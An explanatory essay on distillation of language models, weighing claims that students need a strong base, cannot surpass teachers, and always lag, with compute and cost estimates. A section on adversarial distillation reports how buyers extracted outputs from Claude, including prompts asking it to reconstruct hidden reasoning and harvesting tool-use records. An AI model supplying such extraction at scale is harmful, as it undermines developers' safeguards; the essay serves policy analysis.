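# Does distillation need a strong student model, and can it ever overtake the frontier?

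## What is distillation, and what is claimed about its limits?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Helen Toner of Georgetown University says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean developed the technique at Google in 2015 for image and speech recognition. It let them move much of what a large model had learned into a smaller one that cost less to run. AI companies still do this with their own models. Google, for example, distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

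The word now also covers a practice in which a developer pays for access to a competitor's model, sends it millions of questions, and trains its own model on the replies. Most of the public argument about distillation concerns this practice, because it might let a company or country with fewer chips stay close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence. A common view is that distillation helps only developers who already have a good model and plenty of computing power, and that it lets them follow the leaders closely but never pass them. That view combines several claims, and separating them requires knowing how developers build a language model and which parts of the work a teacher can shorten.

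### How developers make a language model

The first step is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text, including much of the public internet. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question.

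Everything after that is post-training. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer shows the model good answers to many prompts, and the model learns to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a problem many times without being shown an answer, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

These stages depend on each other, as the Washington think tank CNAS stresses in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand tries, and each round of RL gives it sixteen tries. In 98 rounds out of 100, all sixteen fail equally, so the model learns nothing. If fine-tuning first raises the success rate to one in ten, about four rounds in five contain at least one success to learn from. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI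 company Zyphra calls the examples used for this fine-tuning "cold-start" data and considers them useful but not essential. A developer can instead have the model make many attempts and fine-tune it on the few good ones, though this takes extra computing power.

A teacher's outputs can be used at each stage. Before pretraining, the teacher can write extra text or remove errors and duplicates from existing text. For fine-tuning, it can write the example answers. In RL, it can invent problems and grade attempts, but the student has to make the attempts, because RL works by adjusting the model's own behavior (the technical term is on-policy). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, emphasizes this in an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power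 used in RL, and a distiller cannot buy them from anyone.

So a distiller still has to run its own training program. Toner says a teacher's outputs let a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but cannot provide a whole model.

### Probabilities or text

Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The 2015 technique, logit distillation, trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. The technique now in dispute, output distillation, gives the student only the text that the teacher wrote.

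Logit distillation and output distillation would train a student differently on the prompt "She poured the coffee into a". Both change the student's score for each word in proportion to a target minus the student's current probability for that word. Logit distillation uses the teacher's probability for the word as the target. Output distillation uses 1 for the word that the teacher happened to write, here "cup", and 0 for every other word. The figures below are invented, but a real training step uses the same arithmetic.

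| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from logit distillation | Push from output distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| bowl | 0.02 | 0.25 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| all others | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The teacher gives "mug" a substantial probability, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns this directly. A student trained only on the text learns from this example to give "mug" a lower probability, because the teacher wrote a different word. If the teacher gives word *v* the probability *p(v)* and the student gives it *q(v)*, logit distillation minimizes the sum over all words of *p(v)* log(*p(v)*/*q(v)*). Output distillation minimizes −log *q(w)*, where *w* is the one word the teacher wrote.

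The text does carry the same information on average. If the buyer sent this prompt a hundred times, the teacher would write "mug" about thirty times, and the average push would match the logit column. But the buyer would be paying for a hundred replies to learn about one position in one sentence, and a long answer has thousands of positions.

Lambert points out that commercial APIs, through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives replies, do not reveal enough for logit distillation, which leaves buyers little choice of method. Even if buyers had the teacher's probabilities, these would line up with the student's only if both models divided text into the same tokens. The method therefore works most easily within one family of models, according to *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the developer Nous Research. Translating between vocabularies is possible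 but takes extra work.

Developers who hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) routinely distill it by matching its probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a recipe that several leading developers adopted this year. They train separate copies of a model by RL, one for mathematics, one for programming and so on, and then distill these specialists into a single student. The student writes its own text, and the specialists supply probabilities for every token of it. These teachers are usually no larger than the student. When a technical report credits "distillation" for a model's strength, the developer may therefore have distilled its own models rather than a rival's. Results from this recipe also do not carry over directly to a company that can only buy text from another company's model.

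Current models reason at length before they answer, but most American developers hide that reasoning from customers, partly to make distillation harder. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, judges that outputs without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Distillers therefore look for ways to extract the reasoning.

### What buyers take

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of what they look for. Its accusations cover four Chinese companies and at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Three kinds of material stand out.

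The most familiar kind of distillation data is the worked solution, which consists of a problem, the steps of reasoning and the answer, and is used for fine-tuning. Where the teacher's own reasoning is hidden, a customer can ask it for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that gave its model Claude a finished response and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind it. The result is a reconstruction, which may not match how the model reached the response. Finding good prompts is now often harder than getting them answered, according to Lambert, who puts the size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts.

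Records of tool use show a model working as an agent. In a programming task, the model might open a file, run a test, read the error message, change two lines and run the test again. Such text is scarce on the internet because people seldom write down each step as they work. Anthropic reports that the two largest campaigns in its February account sought these records. Lambert agrees that Claude was an unusually good teacher of tool use in early 2026, though he expected the advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

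When the teacher only grades, the student still writes the answers, so the attempts are its own, as RL requires. CNAS argues that a capable grader matters more as tasks get harder, because a simple program can check a sum, but judging whether someone has converted a large codebase to another language without breaking it takes skill. Lambert doubts that distillers get much from this. He argues that grading by a model is messy and that calling the strongest models throughout an RL run would cost too much. The one campaign in which Anthropic reported grading involved about 150,000 exchanges for all purposes, a tiny number for training a language model. CNAS makes a good case that grades from a strong teacher would be worth having, but there is little evidence that anyone has obtained them on a scale that matters.

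### Threshold, ceiling and lag

The common view of distillation contains three separate claims.

**The threshold claim** is that only an already strong student benefits from distillation. People assume this more often than they say it. The research group Epoch AI comes close to saying it in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which observes that smaller students absorb less from the same teacher and that distillers probably still need to do large-scale RL themselves. By contrast, Lambert says a developer without a full training pipeline can get massive gains in particular skills from a quick round of distillation. The claim is also ambiguous, because "strong" can describe the student model or the company that trains it. Anthropic's statement that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips is about the company, and it could be true even if quite weak models made good students.

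**The ceiling claim** is that a student cannot exceed its teacher. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected (no relation to Interconnects), writes in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that the student "can never be more capable than the teacher model". Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* makes a looser claim, that relying too much on distillation caps how good a Chinese model can become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. His claim is looser still, because it describes what distillers can do now without setting a limit on the future. Lambert rejects the strict claim because Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet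 was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus.

**The lag claim** is that a distiller always trails a moving frontier. Epoch AI holds a qualified version. It argues that using a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, which makes overtaking easier later, but that only faster innovation offers a chance of overtaking. In another essay, *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays Xu's version, that companies addicted to distillation never learn the techniques they would need to lead. Wildeford and Bearman dispute the claim in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. They argue that distillation also improves a follower's starting position for building the next generation of models, especially now that AI systems help with AI research.

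The ceiling claim and the lag claim are separate, and either can hold without the other. Suppose a company releases a model in January. A distiller spends two months collecting outputs and three months training, and by June has a student that beats the January model. The ceiling claim has failed, but if the leader released something better in May, the distiller is still behind. Now suppose the student stops just short of its teacher, and its developer then adds a new training method and takes the lead. Copying had a ceiling in this case, but the developer escaped the lag. This is close to Xu's considered view that a model cannot outgrow its teacher by copying, but the people who build it can, "whether the teacher keeps teaching or not". The threshold claim is independent of both, since a weak student might gain a great deal from a teacher and still end up far behind.

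The claimed lag can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, or forward, as the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two measures match only while both sides keep improving at the same steady pace. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider a case where they would differ, asking what the gap between American and Chinese models would look like if American companies deliberately slowed down. A follower that depends on the leader's outputs would narrow the gap and then run short of better material to copy, whereas one with strong research of its own could keep improving.

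These claims affect how much a rival state would gain by stealing a model's weights. A thief with the weights and enough hardware can run the full model, alter it and build on it. If the threshold claim is right, theft offers most to a state whose developers are too weak to learn much from text bought from a stronger model. If there is a ceiling, the weights provide whatever distillation can't copy. If there is an unavoidable lag, stealing the weights saves the months a distiller would spend catching up, and the stolen model may be one that its developer has never put on sale. But if all three claims are false, a state whose developers already distill well has much less reason to steal.

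## How capable must the student model be already?

The threshold claim goes back to the spring of 2023, when university groups were fine-tuning small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) on ChatGPT's answers. Several groups reported that their copies were nearly as good as the original, and Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If they were right, no company could keep a lead for long while selling access to its model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and concluded that they were much weaker than they looked.

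### Style without knowledge

The Berkeley researchers collected ChatGPT replies that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website. They fine-tuned three base models on this text: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. The largest training set held 150 million tokens.

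About 70 crowd workers then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They judged roughly 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of exam knowledge, programming and factual recall, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT text did not.

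The crowd workers were responding to style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one, and after fine-tuning on 150 million tokens it did so in 81%. Asked a technical question about reinforcement learning, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong in a way that someone without training in the field could easily miss.

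Gudibande and colleagues explained the result by noting that a base model learns its facts and skills during pretraining, and that their fine-tuning data amounted to about a thousandth of the pretraining text. They argued that so little text can teach a model to bring out what it already knows but can add very little. It may even do harm, because when the teacher states a fact that the student never learned, the student practices stating things it doesn't know. They therefore advised open developers to build better base models rather than collect more of ChatGPT's answers.

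One of their own experiments complicates this. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions test, and trained LLaMA only on those.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B, score on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B, score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

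ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the targeted questions closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT, and 5 of the 14 points for the 7B model. Six thousand examples cannot contain the answers to the whole test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to reply in a few plain words, which brought out facts LLaMA already had. Still, a fairly weak student got better at a particular job quickly and cheaply. The study is evidence against being able to copy everything ChatGPT could do into a 13B model by training it on casual conversations. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of text, and the paper lists RL and better-chosen data among the approaches it did not try.

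### What reasoning traces changed

A ChatGPT answer from 2023 mostly gave a conclusion with some explanation. A reasoning trace, the long text in which newer models work through a problem before they answer, also contains failed attempts, checks and changes of direction. A student trained on such traces can learn a way of working that it can apply to problems its teacher never saw.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained by RL to reason at length. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), also describes six smaller students, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples written by R1, with no RL afterward. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first try. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists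 of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
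| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student has as many parameters as the GPT-2 model from the Berkeley experiment, yet it scored three times as high as GPT-4o in the mathematics competition. In science it scored only 33.8%, far behind GPT-4o, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The difference fits the Berkeley explanation. A student can make up for weak algebra by writing out its steps and checking them, but this won't supply a chemistry fact it never learned.

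Size is also only a rough guide to how good a student is. The Llama 70B student is more than twice as large as the Qwen 32B student but did slightly worse in mathematics.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the words that became more likely after fine-tuning on reasoning traces were mostly ones such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which they class as speaking style. A teacher's style was of little use to the student in 2023, but it may be a good part of what the student gains in reasoning, since a model that writes "wait" is likely to go back over its last step.

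The traces should not get all the credit, because the student models had improved along with the text. The Qwen models had far better pretraining than GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

DeepSeek did find something like a threshold, but in RL, and in its experiments weaker students had a greater need for a teacher. When it applied RL directly to a 7B and a 16B model, AIME scores barely moved, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Large gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. One exception in the same paper was a 7B model specialized in mathematics, which reached 22% through RL, against 8% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Even at 32 billion parameters, RL alone brought a Qwen model to 47.0% on AIME, while distillation from R1 brought one to 72.6%.

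Small students have trouble with long traces. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set came from a 32B reasoning model and was long, with frequent backtracking, while the other came from an ordinary 32B model and was short. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Student | After long traces | After short solutions |
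|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students show the same switch, somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experiment compares two kinds of training text without comparing trained students with untrained ones, so it cannot show that the small models learned nothing from long traces, or that a student must be a minimum size to learn from a reasoning model. Training on a mixture of one long trace to every four short solutions brought the 3B Qwen student's score to 45.9, better than either kind alone.

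DeepSeek's 1.5B student nevertheless did well on long traces. One likely reason is that DeepSeek used more than a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues. Knowledge of the subject may be another reason. They found that a 1.5B Qwen model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than the general model of the same size, and they suspect that small models struggle mainly because they lack such knowledge.

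### When the teacher is too far ahead

A student can also do worse because its teacher is too good, which researchers call the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful measurements of it. The paper fits a formula to almost 700 distillation runs done at Apple, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters.

The formula predicts the student's loss on ordinary text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token: it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.48 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8.4%, and a loss of 2.45 to about 8.6%. The formula is easiest to read in three lines:

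Lₛ = Lₜ + M × R

R = (A / Nₛ^α + B / Dₛ^β)^γ

M = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

- Lₛ is the student's loss after distillation, and Lₜ is the teacher's loss.
- Nₛ is the student's number of parameters, and Dₛ is the number of tokens in its distillation text.
- L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach through ordinary pretraining on Dₛ tokens, without a teacher.
- The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results: A = 2,243, B = 24,181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637, γ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315 and f₁ = 0.090.

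The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall, M × R. R depends only on the student and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. M depends on how far ahead the teacher is and grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore has a lower loss but increases the shortfall. For a large student, R is small, so the shortfall stays small and the student gains most of the teacher's improvement. For a small student, the growing shortfall eventually outweighs the improvement.

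A student with 0.2 billion parameters and 128 billion tokens of text would reach a loss of 2.48 through ordinary pretraining, and its R is 3.35. A teacher with 2 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), has a loss of 2.23, which makes M equal to 0.065. The shortfall is 0.065 × 3.35 = 0.22, so the student ends at 2.45. Replacing this teacher with one of 8 billion parameters lowers the teacher's loss to 2.00 but raises M to 0.140 and the shortfall to 0.47. The student then ends at 2.47, slightly worse than with the smaller teacher, because the shortfall rose by 0.25 while the teacher's loss fell by only 0.23.

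The next table repeats the calculation for other teachers and for a student ten times as large. These losses come from the formula, not from training runs.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Loss of 0.2B student | Loss of 2B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pretraining) | – | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| 1B | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| 2B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| 4B | 2.11 | 2.46 | 2.15 |
| 8B | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.11 |

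The 8B teacher is already too strong for the small student, but it is the only one in the table that helps the larger student. The differences are small, and the formula can be off by about 1%, or 0.02, so we can't use it to tell whether a 2B or a 4B teacher suits the small student better. The turning point is real, since Busbridge and colleagues also saw it directly in their training runs.

Their explanation is that a very good teacher has learned patterns that the student cannot represent, and a student that tries to match them loses some accuracy on patterns it can represent. They reproduced the effect in a toy problem that mixed easy and hard cases. As they enlarged the teacher, a small student first improved and then got worse. Giving a teacher of fixed size more training data had a similar effect, so the result depends on how much the teacher has learned, not only on its size.

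An earlier rule predicts the best teacher from size alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, cut models of under 3 billion parameters down to various smaller sizes and distilled each from its uncut original. The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times as large as the student. When they tried the rule on larger models, a 3B student distilled from Llama 2 7B scored 28.5% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, while one distilled from the stronger 13B version scored 26.8%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so this comparison is weak support for the rule, although the 7B teacher's student also did better on a reading test, by 22.5 to 18.9.

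The 2.5 ratio doesn't always hold. In the example above, the best teacher for the 0.2B student is at least ten times its size. That student trains on 128 billion tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues based their rule on experiments that used under 4 billion tokens and students made by trimming the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat a fixed ratio as a special case that applies when every teacher has had the compute-optimal amount of training for its size.

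They also found that a student does better with a teacher when text or computing power is limited, but that ordinary pretraining catches up when there is enough of either. This is because a teacher speeds up learning but does not change what a model of a given size can represent. Ordinary pretraining takes longer to catch up when the student is larger. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to use all of its computing power on the student. A company that copies a rival's model does not have to train a teacher, because the rival has already done so.

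When these experiments used a modest amount of text, weaker students were easier to help, which directly contradicts the threshold claim. The smallest student, with 198 million parameters, did better with distillation than with ordinary pretraining, regardless of which teacher was tested. Larger students gained only if the teacher was strong enough.

### Do these laws apply to purchased text?

Both laws come from logit distillation, whereas a company that uses a rival's API can buy only text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the capacity gap may matter less with text, because it omits much of what the student would struggle to match. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to text as well, but say they cannot be sure. Their models also did little better than chance on reasoning tests, so even for logit distillation, their formula is a better guide to how well a student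 predicts web text than to how well it solves problems.

Li and colleagues compared training students on written solutions from a 72B Qwen model and from a 3B one. The 0.5B student scored 20.4 with the small teacher and 16.9 with the large one, and the 1.5B student also did slightly better with the small teacher. The two teachers were about even for students with 3 billion parameters, and every larger student did better with the large teacher, by 6.6 points for the 7B Qwen model. So a large gap between teacher and student can hurt with text too, but here it hurt only very small students.

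The R1 students are harder to interpret. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 450 times as many as its smallest student, which is far above the ratio the 2.5 rule recommends. The 1.5B student may well have learned more from a teacher closer to its own size. DeepSeek's results cannot rule that out, but they do show that a badly matched teacher can still be very useful. The capacity gap is a reason to choose teachers carefully, but it is probably not much of an obstacle for a developer with a model of hundreds of billions of parameters.

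### How little text a strong student needs

A strong student may need surprisingly little text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and hid most of the reasoning from customers. Two months later, Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported copying some of o1's ability in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). They asked o1-mini, a smaller version, to expand its summaries into full reasoning, and fine-tuned a 72B Qwen model on the results.

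The student already specialized in mathematics, and the researchers had first trained it to write longer, more detailed solutions. They then needed only tens of thousands of distilled examples, whereas Lambert describes a normal fine-tuning set as about a million prompts. The student solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview, the version of o1 then on sale.

As *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out, the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21 problems, so the student did not overtake its teacher, although the result got attention for that. The reported lead of one problem in 30 also means very little. Huang and colleagues give no AIME score for the student before distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of its ability came from o1-mini rather than Qwen. They did show that a good open-weight model and a modest amount of purchased text were enough to come close to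 a product OpenAI had launched ten weeks earlier.

Their second experiment used even less text. They took about 5,000 of the distilled mathematics examples, added Chinese translations, and fine-tuned a general 72B Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 pairs. Three experts graded its answers to 100 everyday and technical questions. Although the training examples were all about mathematics, the average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. Factual accuracy stayed flat on one test, dropped slightly on a second, and fell from 69.1% to 62.7% on a third, partly because the model's answers now described search engine queries it had not run and gave made-up results.

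This looks a lot like the 2023 Berkeley result, but with a far stronger student. People preferred the model's answers after training, but its knowledge had not increased. A small amount of teacher data can improve a strong base model a lot because the model already contains most of what the student needs.

Huang and colleagues were uneasy about how well distillation had worked. They warned that laboratories which get quick results from someone else's model would put less into computing infrastructure and into their own methods for search and reasoning. With less infrastructure, these laboratories would find original research harder and rely on distillation even more. Huang and colleagues worried most about young researchers, who might learn to write clever prompts without learning how to build a reasoning model. They wanted laboratories to keep doing basic research alongside distillation.

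The warning is an argument about people and institutions, and the experiments do not test it. A team can have a strong student model and still lack the skills to make the next one without help, and the benchmark scores do not measure those skills.

### A cliff or a slope?

In mathematics, the evidence suggests that there is no sharp threshold below which students gain nothing from a strong teacher. Weaker students gain too, but they end up further behind. The R1 students built on Qwen rise from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.5% at 7 billion and 69.7% at 14 billion, then level off at 72.6%, not far below their teacher. The switch between long and short traces in Li and colleagues' results concerns which text suits a student best. A developer with a small model can respond by mixing in easier examples or picking a teacher closer to it in ability.

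The student's starting capability matters more for knowledge than for reasoning, as the smallest R1 student's science score suggests. The closest thing to a sharp threshold in these experiments is in RL, where a weak model needs some first successes to learn from and distillation can provide them.

None of this work covers long tasks with tools, which the largest distillers accused by Anthropic were after. On those tasks, gradual gains in ability could look like a sudden threshold. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60%. A developer who measured only how many tasks were finished could easily conclude that distillation had done nothing for the weaker student.

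## How much computing power does a distiller need?

The threshold claim, applied to the company that trains the student, means that only a developer with a lot of computing power can make use of a rival's outputs. A distiller may have to pay for a base model, the teacher's text, fine-tuning on that text, and related experiments and RL. Fine-tuning on a huge amount of purchased text may cost around $100,000, while a company that wants to stay near the frontier can spend a thousand times as much on experiments in a year.

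### Fine-tuning on purchased text

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated how much text two of the accused Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, might have taken from Claude. He multiplied their roughly 16.4 million reported exchanges by an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each to get roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's own institute, held 20 billion. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 4 billion for the R1 students, based on 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each.

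The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and it may include the same text many times. When a model works with tools, each new request usually contains the whole conversation so far, so a task with twenty steps can produce twenty exchanges that largely repeat one another. A distiller would also throw away bad replies. 150 billion tokens is therefore probably a high estimate of the distinct, usable text.

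Training on that much text takes surprisingly little computing power. A standard rule allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition to run the token through the model, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, and the rule counts only the parameters in that part, called active parameters. R1 has 37 billion active parameters out of its 671 billion. Fine-tuning a model like it on 150 billion tokens therefore takes:

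6 × 37 billion × 150 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the fine-tuning would add about 0.8% to that. With 400 billion tokens, it would add 2.2%. Even if all 44.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusations went to one student, at 25,000 tokens each, fine-tuning on them would add about 6%.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, assumes that an Nvidia H800 chip performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that training uses 15% to 35% of this capacity, and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, the fine-tuning would take 27,000 to 62,000 chip-hours and cost between $40,000 and $190,000. A cluster of 512 chips would finish in two to five days.

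The rule leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant tokens in long texts. A second pass through the text also doubles the computation required. The chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, active or not, so a very small cluster may be unable to do the job. But these corrections would have to be enormous to make fine-tuning a major expense for a large developer.

### The price of the text

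Buying the text costs more than training on it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs a third as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The hosting company Doubleword lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which implies roughly $9 and $45 for Fable 5. At those prices, 150 billion tokens would cost $6.8 million if all were output and $1.4 million if nearly all were input. A dataset the size of DeepSeek's would cost at most $180,000. Distillers who use resold accounts may pay less.

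A distiller who pays for API access is using someone else's chips. Lambert says in Interconnects that generating synthetic text for Olmo 3 took millions of chip-hours, compared with the tens of thousands needed to fine-tune on 150 billion tokens. He describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for anyone, because customers pay by the token without committing to a large cluster. This is especially useful to Chinese developers, who may have more money than they can spend on chips. Getting into a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

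Anthropic's statement that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips is therefore hard to accept for the purchase and the fine-tuning, but it makes more sense for the rest of a developer's work.

### Experiments and final training runs

Developers use most of their research computing to try out ideas at small scale, generate data, and train models that they do not release. Denain and Wu estimated how much goes to the final training runs, meaning all the pretraining and post-training of the released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development (R&D) when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of each released model and the amount of text it trained on, or used a rough range where the company had not published enough.

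| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $480 million) | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) | $109 million |

A follower can see which ideas worked for the leader, so it should need fewer experiments and be able to put a larger share of its computing into final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of a very large distillation campaign, fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, almost the same as Z.ai's, though that figure is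 somewhat too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to show how distillation changes a research budget. But by these figures, MiniMax still spent more than three quarters of its R&D computing budget on work other than final runs. Buying 150 billion tokens from Claude at the highest price above would have cost MiniMax about 5% of its R&D computing budget.

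RL has also become a large operation, and developers have to run it on their own models. Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which the model attempts tasks) for K3, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

### How much computing power does distillation save?

Fine-tuning takes under 1% of the computing power that went into R1, but a distiller doesn't save the other 99%, since it still needs a base model and usually RL. In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capability with several times less computing power overall, but probably not ten times less. It chose ten as the test because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai put together.

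Without distillation, the R1 students would have needed several times more pretraining to reach their science scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times more to reach their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI distrusts the larger number because it comes from a single subject. A developer without a teacher would also use RL rather than rely on pretraining alone, so the real saving is smaller than a comparison with pretraining suggests. A note in the essay describes these students as products of logit distillation, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on text, which makes them more relevant to a company that buys text than Epoch AI supposed.

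Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as the most that distillation could have contributed.

Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from its larger ones and which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, particularly those that require recalling facts. People's preferences were a poor measure of knowledge in the Berkeley experiment too. OpenAI also has full access to the teacher model, which a rival would not have.

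These cases are hard to combine because one measures pretraining, another the number of tokens and another the number of parameters. Epoch AI acknowledges that it isn't clear how each converts into computing power. None compares two otherwise identical training programs, one with a stronger teacher and one without. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. "Several-fold" is a reasonable guess, but the evidence can't support a more exact figure.

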